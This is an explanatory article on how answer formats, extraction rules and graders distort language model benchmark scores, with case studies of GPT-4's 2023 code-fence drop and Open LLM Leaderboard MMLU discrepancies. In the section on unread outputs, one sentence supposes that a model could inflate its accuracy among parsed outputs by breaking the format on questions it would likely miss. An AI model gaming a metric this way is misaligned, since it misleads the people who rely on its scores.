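# How output format and answer parsing distort language model benchmark scores

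## How a model's text becomes a benchmark score

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with reference answers. An evaluator gives the questions to a model, marks each answer right or wrong, and reports the share of right answers as the model's score. Common benchmarks include GSM8K (grade-school word problems in arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects), and GPQA (graduate-level science). Lambert says in his lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that developers use these scores to choose training data, settings and the version they ship.

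A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its answer is somewhere in that text. The grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, reads the text and marks the answer right or wrong. The score therefore depends on both how many problems the model solves and how many of its answers the grader can find and read. Some models use markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, and put the final answer in bold or inside a code fence, the triple backticks that mark a block of code. Others use `\boxed{}`, a command from the typesetting language LaTeX that draws a frame around a result. A change in the answer format or the grader's rules can move a score by tens of points even when the model solves the same problems.

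### From question to score

Evaluation starts with a prompt template, the fixed wording around each question. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, found a different template for GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, in each of four public codebases. Two of them require a last line with "Answer:" and a letter, while another only tells the model to think step by step. A grader can miss a correct answer if it doesn't match the template, for instance if it searches for "Answer:" when the template doesn't require it. Lambert, drawing on a 2024 survey of prompting, says such mismatches can lower a score from 60% to near zero. Wording alone seems to matter less for recent models. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the sampling temperature for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread too small to be statistically significant on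 198 questions.

Next the model generates its text, and its training can override the prompt. Lambert gives the example of two mathematics training sets, NuminaMath, which puts a final answer in `\boxed{42}`, and MetaMath, which puts it after "The answer is:". A model trained on one format may keep using it when the prompt asks for the other. The text can also come back empty or cut off well below the length limit, which Epoch AI found with some companies that host open models.

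Generation ends when the model emits an end marker, when a stop rule applies, or when the output reaches a token limit. If that happens before the model has written its answer, the output contains no answer to grade. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K and changed only the token limit. The score was 0.08% at 8 tokens, 51.55% at 256, and 93.18% at 1,024. The limit cut short 59.2% of outputs at 256 tokens and 0.2% at 1,024. Raising it to 4,096 did not improve the score. In a separate run, Verma switched on the model's reasoning mode, in which it writes out its thinking before it answers. With a limit of 256 tokens for thinking and answer combined, the model used all of them on thinking and scored 8.4%.

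Then comes extraction. An extraction rule picks the final answer out of the output, often by means of a regular expression, which is a pattern describing a string of characters. The share of outputs from which the rule obtains any answer is the parse rate. Verma isolated this step too, by saving one set of GSM8K outputs from Qwen3-8B and applying three rules to the identical text:

| Rule | Correct answers out of 1,319 | Score |
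|---|---|---|
| Last number anywhere in the output | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after the marker `####` | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Phrases such as "answer is", or an equals sign at the end; otherwise the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

The marker rule missed answers that appeared away from the marker. The phrase rule's patterns also matched intermediate arithmetic, and in those cases it compared the wrong number with the reference answer. A high parse rate therefore doesn't guarantee that a rule extracted the model's final answer.

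After extracting the answer, the grader normalizes it and the reference answer by rewriting both in a common form, so that 18, $18 and 18.0 count as the same. Evaluators decide how much to normalize. The *Scoring & Metrics* guide for lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks, lists options for exact matching that ignore case, punctuation, or chosen characters such as commas and dollar signs. Without the option to ignore commas, the grader marks "1,000" wrong when the reference answer is "1000".

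The comparison can also go wrong. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a report on an open contest in solving linguistics olympiad problems, describes an automatic grader that compares lists of answers by position, so one missing or shifted line can reduce a whole row's score to zero even when the later items are right. Light repairs, such as removing item labels and unpacking lists written as JSON (a common data format), raised the score of one run of Anthropic's Claude Opus from 61.0 to 75.1 and one of GLM-5.2 from 30.5 to 45.0. The repairs lowered no scores and left those of already clean runs unchanged.

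Last, the program averages the marks, and this hides decisions about failed and repeated attempts. lm-evaluation-harness, if it has several responses to a question, by default counts only the first, so a correct second response earns nothing. In its comparison of hosting companies, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then entered them as wrong answers, which substantially lowered the scores of companies that limited its request rate. (For the scores on its public hub, the group normally clears such errors before it reports anything.)

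Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, a paper on bias in multiple-choice tests, express the core of this path as a composition of functions. Simplified, the prediction for a question q is

X(M(P(q)))

where P builds the prompt, M is the model and X is the extraction function, which maps any output to one of the candidate answers. Only M belongs to the model. The evaluator chooses P and X, and a different choice of either can change the prediction.

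### Four ways to read an answer

The oldest common method gives the model a multiple-choice question, computes the probability the model assigns to each option as the next piece of text (the letter alone or the full wording), and takes the most probable option as the answer. The result is deterministic and needs no parsing. Lambert reports that this method became the standard for models fresh from pretraining, which could not always answer in a clean format, and that since about 2024 the standard for models with further training has been to generate text and extract an answer from it.

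Scoring by option probabilities also depends on format, because the option letter has to be a natural continuation at the position where the program reads the probabilities. Verma tested Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions. Extracting answers from generated text gave a score of 77.20%, and reading option probabilities after a plain prompt with five worked examples gave 75.80%. But when Verma put the question inside the model's chat template, the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's, and read the letter probabilities at the first position of the reply, the score fell to 21.10%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The same mismatch lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 12.6 points and Mistral-7B's by 1.6. Verma did not establish why the models differ so much. The parse rate does not reveal this failure, because one option always has the highest probability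 and so every question yields an answer.

Regular expressions take little compute, are transparent and repeatable, and remain the usual method for extracting short answers from text. Evaluators try to match the rule to the prompt. In NVIDIA's evaluation software, the default rule extracts the last `\boxed{}` in the output because the default prompt asks for one. The software's instruction page, *Math (natural language)*, tells users who change the prompt to change the rule too. Evaluators can also apply several rules to the same outputs. The lm-evaluation-harness *Filters* guide describes this setup, in which each rule gets its own row in the results. This makes it easy to compare strict grading, which counts an answer only in the prescribed format, with lenient grading, which counts a correct answer wherever and however it appears.

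Equal mathematical answers can be written in different ways, so many evaluators compare them symbolically instead of matching characters. Math-Verify, a Hugging Face library, does this in three steps, according to its description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. First, it searches the output with a series of patterns, from the most specific answer format to the most general, and prefers later matches to earlier ones. It then converts the match into an expression in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Finally, it compares this expression with the reference, treating 1/2, 0.5 and `\frac{1}{2}` as equal. The conversion can fail on ordinary answers. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* lists some that the company's earlier grader could not parse, including "100%", a union of two intervals, and `\boxed{5}` in the middle of a plain sentence. The earlier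 grader also converted the equation of a plane into the number 0.

Symbolic comparison still requires an extracted answer. On MATH, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) traced most extraction failures to outputs with no boxed final answer, and fewer to errors in the symbolic parser.

The remaining method uses an LLM judge, a second language model that extracts the answer, grades it, or does both. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) combined these methods, using regular expressions for the letters in MMLU-Redux (a corrected version of MMLU), Math-Verify for mathematics, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The judge marked each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, and only correct answers earned credit. A judge handles bold type and paraphrase far better than a pattern does, and Lambert notes that evaluators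 adopted judges as extractors for this flexibility. But judges also accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones, and Epoch AI warns that the choice of judge can noticeably change a score.

### A letter in bold

MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, A to J. Its prompt asks the model to reason step by step and then finish with "the answer is" and a letter. Nowak and colleagues reproduce the first pattern in its grading code:

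`answer is \(?([A-J])\)?`

The pattern begins with the literal text "answer is" and one space. Next, `\(?` matches an optional opening parenthesis, `([A-J])` matches one capital letter from A to J and stores it as the answer, and `\)?` matches an optional closing parenthesis. The following examples show the pattern's results for different ways of choosing option C.

| Model's last line | Letter extracted |
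|---|---|
| `The answer is C` | C |
| `The answer is (C)` | C |
| `The answer is **C**` | none |
| `The answer is: C` | none |
| `The answer is \boxed{C}` | none |
| `The answer is Boron, option C` | B |

In the third line, the double asterisks are markdown for bold type, so a reader of the formatted text sees a bold C. The match fails because the pattern permits only a parenthesis or a letter after the space, and the raw text has an asterisk there. The last line shows a different error. The pattern doesn't require the letter to stand alone, so the program takes the first letter of "Boron" as an answer.

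When this pattern fails, MMLU-Pro's code tries looser ones, which would catch the bold C but have drawbacks covered in the discussion of lenient grading. Models vary considerably in how often they need these fallbacks. Nowak and colleagues tested 13 open models using a similar pattern, adapted to read the full wording of an option. It matched over 95% of outputs for most models, but only 72.75% and 83.75% for two small DeepSeek models. They inspected these failures manually and traced them mainly to formatting, such as missing spaces.

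### The arithmetic of missed and false credit

Let a be the model's true accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly. Let r be the share of its correct answers that the grader credits, and f the share of its wrong answers that the grader credits. The expected score S is

S = a·r + (1 − a)·f

The first term counts correct answers that the grader recognized, the second wrong answers that slipped through. A correct answer marked wrong is missed credit, a wrong answer marked right is false credit, and the distortion is the difference between them:

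S − a = (1 − a)·f − a·(1 − r)

The formula comes from medical testing and surveys, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the classical misclassification relationship. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges, but it holds for any grader that marks answers right or wrong. In that paper's example, the grader marks 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones as right. It overrates every model with a true accuracy below 75% and underrates every model above that. A model with a true accuracy of 50% scores 60%, and one at 90% scores 84%.

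If r and f are the same for all models, and r is larger than f, the ranking stays the same. The grader only shrinks the gaps between models, multiplying them by r − f, which is 0.6 in this example. Format can change the ranking because r differs from model to model. With a strict grader that gives no false credit, f = 0 and S = a·r. Suppose Model 1 solves 60% of the problems, and the grader can read 95% of its correct answers. Model 2 solves 70%, but the grader can read only 75% of its correct answers.

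- Model 1: 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57
- Model 2: 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525

The better model comes out 4.5 points behind. The weaker model (1) scores higher than the stronger one (2) when r₁/r₂ is greater than a₂/a₁, where r is a model's readable share and a is its accuracy. Here r₁/r₂ is 0.95/0.75, or about 1.27, and a₂/a₁ is 0.70/0.60, or about 1.17. When two models are nearly equal in accuracy, as models near the top of a leaderboard often are, a slight difference in r can reverse their order. The same arithmetic applies to one model over time, as when GPT-4 appeared to decline in 2023 after it began putting code fences around its programs.

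An evaluator who knows r and f can solve the formula for the true accuracy:

a = (S − f) / (r − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. Lee and colleagues estimate the two rates from a sample of answers that humans have also graded. In one of their examples, about 200 such answers narrow the confidence interval for *a* to less than ten points. The correction is limited for format problems because the rates describe how a particular grader scores a particular model's writing, so a new model that writes differently needs a new sample.

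### What unread outputs leave open

Even without a labelled sample, the parse rate bounds true accuracy, provided that the grader makes no errors on the outputs it reads and counts every unread output as wrong. Let S be the reported score and u the unread share of all outputs. True accuracy is at least S, because every credited answer is right, and at most S + u, because any correct answers the grader missed are among the unread outputs.

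For the two models above, we assume for simplicity that the grader fails equally often on right and wrong answers. True accuracy then lies between 0.57 and 0.62 for model 1, with 5% of outputs unread, and between 0.525 and 0.775 for model 2, with 25% unread. The second range contains the first, so the strict scores can't show which model is better. Real parse rates vary at least this much. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured failures of regular expressions across many open models. On MMLU-Pro, it found 1.3% of outputs unreadable for Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 and 47.4% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama-3 model. The bounds also fail if the rule sometimes extracts the wrong text, as Verma's phrase rule did. With a 100% parse rate, the upper and lower bounds would then be the same incorrect number.

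Dropping the unread outputs and reporting accuracy among the parsed ones, S/(1 − u), gives the true accuracy only if the unread questions are as hard as the rest. The example assumed this, so the formula gives the true value for model 2, 0.525/0.75 = 0.70. The formula would still give 0.70 if the model had failed all the unread questions, which would make its true accuracy 0.525, or solved all of them, which would make it 0.775.

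The assumption may not hold, and the error can run either way. In the *BERT-as-a-Judge* data, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model left more outputs unreadable on harder benchmarks, with 0.1% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, 12.3% on MMLU-Pro and 21.2% on GPQA. EuroLLM with 1.7 billion parameters showed the opposite pattern, with 98.7% unreadable on ARC-Easy and 69.9% on MMLU-Pro, so its accuracy among parsed outputs on ARC-Easy would rest on about one question in 77. These are differences between benchmarks, and the pattern within a single benchmark may be weaker. Within a benchmark, token limits probably leave more outputs unreadable on hard problems, which tend to need longer working. A model could also raise its accuracy among parsed outputs by breaking the format on questions it would probably get wrong.

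### Formats with several parts

Many output formats have several parts that must all be correct. For example, a call to a software tool needs the correct function name, field names, quotation marks and brackets. If an output has k parts, and each is correct with probability q independently of the others, the whole output passes with probability q^k.

| Chance that each part is right (q) | 1 part | 5 parts | 10 parts |
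|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

With ten parts, raising q from 0.80 to 0.99 raises the pass rate from 11% to 90%. Someone who sees only the pass rates of successive versions of a model could easily conclude that it had gained a new ability.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric can make abilities seem absent in small models and suddenly present in large ones. Their example is adding long numbers under exact matching, where every digit has to be right. When they regraded the same outputs from OpenAI's GPT-3 family by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens would have to change to reach the correct answer, the sudden jump became a smooth improvement with model size. On BIG-Bench, a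 large collection of tasks, over 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had annotated appeared under two metrics, exact string match and all-or-nothing multiple-choice grading.

The formula q^k assumes that parts fail independently. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation, and it may be a poor one for formats, because a model that has not learned a format tends to get many parts wrong at once. If all parts fail together, the pass rate is q. With no assumption about how errors coincide, the pass rate can lie anywhere between q and 1 − k(1 − q), or between q and zero where that expression is negative. For ten parts at q = 0.95, the range is 0.50 to 0.95, and independence gives 0.60. So q^k shows how smooth progress could produce a jump, but determining whether it produced a particular jump requires examining the individual outputs.

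### Format artifacts and the format tax

A low score under a demanding format can reflect a format artifact or a format tax, which call for different remedies. A format artifact is a difference in scores caused by how answers are written or read. It changes r or f in the accounting formula, but not a. A format tax is a real loss of accuracy from having to use a particular format, and it lowers a. For example, a template that requires the answer before any working may lead a model to wrong answers it would otherwise have avoided.

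Regrading saved outputs largely separates grading errors from the format's effect on the model's answers. Verma's 36-point spread between extraction rules came entirely from grading, because the text never changed. If a careful reader finds the correct answer in an output that the program marked wrong, the grader is at fault. If the answer in the output is wrong, regrading can't show whether the model would have done better in another format. Testing that requires a second set of outputs to the same questions without the format requirement, and a grader that reads both sets equally well. Otherwise the comparison mixes the format's effect on the answers with grading errors. Outputs that hit the token limit fit neither category well, because the answer is missing from the text but a longer limit may recover it.

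In the linguistics contest, thirty-three teams tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. It lowered scores on average, and none of the top six teams kept it. *The IOL-AI Challenge* attributes the drop to harder answer extraction and lost computing time. If that is right, at least part of the drop is a measurement artifact. But the teams responded by changing their prompts, and if the reasoning had been helping on some problems, they gave up that accuracy to make answers easier to parse.

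Constrained decoding forces each generated token to fit a grammar, such as that of JSON. This prevents most syntax errors, and so most outputs the parser can't read, but the required format can still make the model's answers less accurate. Measuring that loss requires checking the answers as well as the parse rate.

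## GPT-4 in 2023: code fences and an apparent decline

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and an updated version in June. By July many users were complaining that it had become worse, and Peter Welinder, the company's vice president of product, had publicly denied it. Then *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), by three computer scientists at Stanford and Berkeley, seemed to prove the users right. The paper compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and of its cheaper predecessor, GPT-3.5. Among other results, it reported that the share of GPT-4's programming answers that passed an automatic judge had fallen from 52% to 10%. The June model had written more working programs for those problems than the March model, but it had put them inside code fences.

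### The code test

The authors took the 50 newest "easy" problems from LeetCode, a website for practicing programming. The earliest public solutions dated from December 2022, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Each prompt contained the problem description and a Python template, and asked for the code only. The authors submitted each answer, unedited, to LeetCode's online judge, which runs each submission against a set of tests. They called an answer "directly executable" if the judge accepted it.

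In the paper's example, the two versions of GPT-4 wrote almost the same program. The June version added a few comments, which Python ignores, and put the program inside a code fence labeled "python". A chat window uses the fence to display the program in a separate box, but the fence's backticks aren't valid Python, so the program can't run with the fence included.

For a later version of the study, the authors removed the non-code text and judged the same outputs again. The table gives both results as counts, converted from percentages.

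| Model version | Accepted as sent | Accepted after stripping | Working programs accepted as sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 26 of 50 (52%) | 26 of 50 (52%) | 26 of 26 |
| GPT-4, June | 5 of 50 (10%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 5 of 35 |
| GPT-3.5, March | 11 of 50 (22%) | 23 of 50 (46%) | 11 of 23 |
| GPT-3.5, June | 1 of 50 (2%) | 24 of 50 (48%) | 1 of 24 |

The last column is the readable share r from the accounting formula, provided that stripping never broke a program the judge had already accepted. For GPT-4 in June, the formula gives 0.70 × 5/35 = 0.10, which is the raw score.

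Extra text also distorted the comparison between the two models. In March, GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 30 points on the raw outputs but by 6 points, or three problems, with the extra text removed. Most of the 30-point gap came from how often each model returned bare code, but someone choosing between them for a programming tool would have seen a large difference in skill.

### How much fifty problems can show

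The raw fall from 26 to 5 is far too large to be chance. It is more than four standard errors if the March and June answers are independent samples. The rise from 26 to 35 after stripping the code fences is much less certain. The 18-point difference has a standard error of just under 10 points, so it is about 1.9 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.06), with a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to +37 points. The June model may well have become better at these problems, but the counts alone don't establish it.

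Both versions answered the same 50 problems, though, so a paired test would be more appropriate. Such a test ignores the problems on which the versions agree and looks only at those that one solved and the other didn't. Let c be the number of problems that the March version solved and the June version failed. The June version solved nine more in total, so it must have solved c + 9 that the March version failed. An exact test then asks how often a fair coin tossed 2c + 9 times would give a split at least this uneven. The result depends on c:

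| Solved only in March (c) | Solved only in June (c + 9) | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 13 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 14 | 0.064 |
| 8 | 17 | 0.11 |

The improvement is therefore significant at the 5% level only if c is at most 4. If success in March were unrelated to success in June, c would be about 8. It is probably lower, because a problem that is easy for one version tends to be easy for the other, but it may not be close to zero. On a medical licensing exam in the same study, for example, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about 4 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

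Chen and colleagues published all their prompts and responses, so anyone could run the paired test by matching the answers problem by problem and resubmitting them to LeetCode. But the counts in circulation are totals. *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, a 2023 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gives 26 acceptances for March, 5 for June as sent and 35 for June after the fix, but doesn't identify the problems. The pairing hardly matters for the raw fall from 26 to 5, because p stays below 0.001 no matter how many problems were solved in both months.

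A rerun of the same version would also have helped, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey, and the answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes these figures as the closest published counterpart of its own null test, which measures how much results vary when nothing has changed. Chen and colleagues report no such baseline for the code test.

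The judge rejected 45 of the June answers as sent and accepted 30 of those once the extra text was removed, so no significance test is needed to show that the fences affected these outputs.

### Three versions of the study

The first version, of 18 July 2023, covered four tasks: prime numbers, sensitive questions, code and visual reasoning. It reported a drop in directly executable code and named extra non-code text as a likely reason, but it did not give scores with that text removed. Readers could easily interpret the drop as a loss of skill. Gizmodo, which interviewed two of the authors, reported that GPT-4's "coding ability has also deteriorated". Others noticed the code fences immediately. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes the software engineer Simon Willison as saying that "a decent portion of their criticism" concerned whether code came wrapped in markdown backticks.

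Simon Boehm, a deep learning researcher, then took the published outputs, removed the markdown and resubmitted them. Finxter's *No, GPT-4 Doesn't Get Worse Over Time (FUD Debunked)* quotes his conclusion that the June version did significantly better than the March one. The June version did do better, but the totals don't support "significantly".

The second version of *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, from the start of August, added the table of stripped scores, which agree with Boehm's. In a hostile blog post, *ChatGPT Getting Dumber*, Durner complains that the authors didn't credit him. The second version also added a second mathematics task, the opinion survey, the medical exam, a question-answering agent, and composite numbers in the prime-number test. A third version added instruction-following tests. A shorter workshop paper, *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts over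 Time* (2023), kept only mathematics and code.

### Capability and behavior

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, published the best-known criticism within days of the first version. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) distinguishes a model's capability, what it can do, from its behavior, what it does in response to a particular prompt. A model acquires its capabilities mainly in pretraining, which is so expensive that developers don't repeat it for an existing model. But developers regularly fine-tune models, which can bring out or suppress a capability. Capabilities should therefore stay roughly constant across updates while behavior varies, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that everything in the study fits this pattern.

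On the code test, they wrote that the researchers "don't evaluate the correctness of the code" and only check whether it forms a valid program with nothing extraneous. This description of the method is wrong. The study's first version already defined success as acceptance by the online judge, and the second explicitly adds that the answer must be valid Python and pass the tests. A reader made the same objection in the comments at AI Snake Oil (2023), as the newsletter was then called. Boehm's count of 26 acceptances for March also matches the study's 52%, which it wouldn't if the researchers had only checked that the code ran.

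Yet the criticism was correct about what the June score measured. A code fence makes a program fail before any test can run, so the first version gave no information about whether most of the June answers were correct. Its readers could not tell whether the model's programs had improved or worsened.

In the second version of their paper, Chen and colleagues accepted that the code had become more correct, but they still called the June model's behavior "a problematic change". They had asked for "the code only", and the March model returned only code while the June model did not. OpenAI planned to move applications that requested plain "gpt-4" to the June version automatically on 27 June (*Function calling and other API updates*, 2023). A program that ran the model's answers directly could have stopped working that day, even if its developer had changed nothing. In an update on 20 July, OpenAI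 conceded that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", and pointed developers to versions whose behavior it promised not to change.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a change of behavior can hurt users as much as a loss of capability, and that it is little comfort to hear that the ability still exists if the old prompts no longer bring it out. So the two sides disagree less about the fences than about how to describe them. The raw score is a fair measure of whether an unmodified program would keep working. It is a poor measure of programming skill, and headlines about a model becoming dumber treated it as one. (Whether benchmarks should penalize such failures is a wider dispute.)

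### Wrong answers that any parser could read

The study's most famous result, a fall in GPT-4's accuracy at deciding whether a number is prime from 97.6% to 2.4% in the paper's first version, has a different cause. All 500 test numbers were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "yes" and zero by always answering "no". Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 had shifted in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four models were equally bad at the task.

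In the second version of the study, which used 500 primes and 500 composites, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, close to chance, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The two teams chose their composites differently, which may explain why the 84% seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's finding. Chen and colleagues drew theirs uniformly from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which end in an even digit or a 5. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. If the March version of GPT-4 still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right to score 84.0% overall. It could have done this by recognizing the easy composites and guessing "prime" for the rest.

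No extraction rule would have corrected the June answers. The prompt asked the model whether a number was prime, with instructions to think step by step and then answer "[Yes]" or "[No]". The March version wrote 638 characters on average and the June version 3.9, about the length of "[No]". A program can easily parse that answer, but it is wrong for a prime number. The instruction to reason raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, and the June version's by only 0.1 points.

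Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the March version's reasoning was real, since it often listed the possible divisors without dividing by any of them. Their doubt is harder to extend to the other mathematics task, which the paper's second version added. This task asks how many "happy" numbers lie in a short interval, where a number is happy if repeatedly replacing it by the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and its average answer shrank from about 2,160 characters to 10. Without the instruction to reason, the March version scored only 27.0%, so the written steps evidently helped. GPT-4 did lose accuracy on this prompt, though another prompt might have restored it.

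Answer parsing did affect GPT-3.5's results on the prime number questions. In March, the model tended to write "[No]" first and then reason its way to the correct conclusion that the number was prime. Chen and colleagues counted the first answer. Part of GPT-3.5's later rise in accuracy may therefore come from giving the answer after the reasoning, but they don't report how many answers this affected.

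### An agent that appeared to improve

The June update also produced a large gain that seems to involve parsing. Chen and colleagues ran both versions inside an agent built with LangChain, a framework for connecting language models to other software. The agent searches Wikipedia to answer questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several articles. GPT-4's share of exactly matching answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8%.

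The agent required each reply to name an action and then give its text, in a fixed format. In the paper's example, the question was whether two people were Democrats or Republicans. The March version found the correct answer, that both were Democrats, but wrote it in the wrong format, so the agent returned only a message that it could not parse the output. The paper gives such failures as one explanation of the rise. This is plausible because 1.2% is extraordinarily low for the stronger of the two models, but the evidence is weaker than it is for the code results. The paper reports neither a parse rate nor a regraded score, so the share of the 36.6-point rise that comes from parsing is unknown. OpenAI had also trained the June version to produce structured calls to outside functions, which may have helped it follow the agent's format.

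This result also complicates the paper's main explanation, that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, because the same update broke one format and apparently repaired another. Direct tests of instruction following, added in the paper's third version, gave mixed results. For three simple edits (adding commas, removing quotation marks and capitalizing letters), compliance changed by −2, +4 and −1 points. Combining two of these edits produced larger losses, of up to 24 points.

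The steepest fall in those tests was on an instruction to answer yes or no in square brackets, applied to the abstracts of 200 papers. Compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version did put its answers in brackets, but the paper attributes the fall to its consistently capitalizing the first letter. A grader that ignored capitalization would probably have recorded little or no decline. The code fences had caused the same problem in the study's test of code.

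### What the saved outputs settle

Chen and colleagues published the model's answers as well as their scores, so an outsider could correct the code result within weeks. The answers show that the fences caused the fall in the raw score on these 50 problems. Finding out whether the June version would have written better or worse programs if it had left the fences out as instructed would require new answers. The published answers also don't show why the fences appeared. Zou suggested to Gizmodo that much of the change could come from the model "being more conversational", but OpenAI hadn't described its training in enough detail to check. And we can't estimate from one prompt on easy Python problems how often fences distort other benchmarks, many of which extract the code before running it.

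New answers are now hard to obtain. In *Deprecation notice* (2026), a forum member's list gives 26 March 2026 as the March version's shutdown date, and OpenAI's announcement set 23 October 2026 for the June version. OpenAI no longer accepts standard requests for models it has shut down, though it may offer some developers dedicated capacity.

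## Public leaderboards before and after a grader was fixed

A leaderboard applies one grader to many models, so a fault in the grader can change the order of the whole list. The best-documented cases come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran from 2023 to March 2025. It tested every model on the same benchmarks under the same conditions, and had evaluated over 11,000 models when the company archived it, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page. The grading software was lm-evaluation-harness (the Harness), from the non-profit lab EleutherAI. Hugging Face investigated suspicious scores on the benchmarks MMLU and DROP in 2023 and MATH-Hard in 2025.

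### MMLU: three programs for one test

In 2023 users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models had much lower MMLU scores on the leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the software. Meta had adapted the code of the Berkeley team that created MMLU, while the leaderboard used the Harness. Hugging Face also tested a third program, from Stanford's evaluation suite HELM. All three used the same questions and put five worked examples in the prompt, but they read the answer differently:

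- The original Berkeley program compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token, and took the most probable letter.
- HELM had the model generate text and checked whether it produced the correct letter.
- The Harness, in its version of January 2023, compared the probabilities of the complete options, each consisting of the letter and its wording, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch".

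LLaMA-65B scored 63.6% with the original program, 63.7% with HELM and 48.8% with the Harness.

| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
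| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Falcon-40B came third with the first two programs and first with the Harness. The Harness also halved the gap between the best and worst models, from 38 points to 19. The strong models scored lower with it, while the three weakest gained 7 to 10 points from scores that had been close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Part of the reason may be that the probability of a complete option depends on its length and phrasing. The program multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the option. An option with two tokens at a probability of 0.5 each gets 0.5² = 0.25, while one with six tokens at 0.7 each gets 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12, so the shorter option wins although each of its tokens is less probable. Averaging the log probabilities per token would reverse the result. A strong model that would choose the right letter can lose credit this way. A weak model that hasn't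 learned to answer with letters may still assign the highest probability to the wording of the correct option. That would explain the gains at the bottom of the table, but Hugging Face did not test this.

The original program and HELM can disagree too. In Hugging Face's example, the model's most probable next token is "Zygote", which is not an option letter, but the correct letter is the most probable of the four. The original program counts this as correct and HELM counts it as wrong. With five examples in the prompt, the two programs' scores are within 2.4 points of each other for every model, so such cases must have been uncommon or have largely cancelled out.

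The prompts also differed slightly. The Harness left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices:" before the options. The 15-point gap for LLaMA-65B therefore reflects both the prompt and how the evaluation program read the answer, and Hugging Face did not separate the two effects. Regrading saved text, as Boehm had done with GPT-4's programs, could not separate them either, because two of the three evaluation programs never had the model generate text.

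Contributors to the Harness rewrote its MMLU test to match the original program, and Hugging Face began running all its models again. Hugging Face did not claim that the original program was the right one. It wrote that choosing the program with the highest average score would bring out the most ability, but that limiting the model to the four answer letters might help weak models too much.

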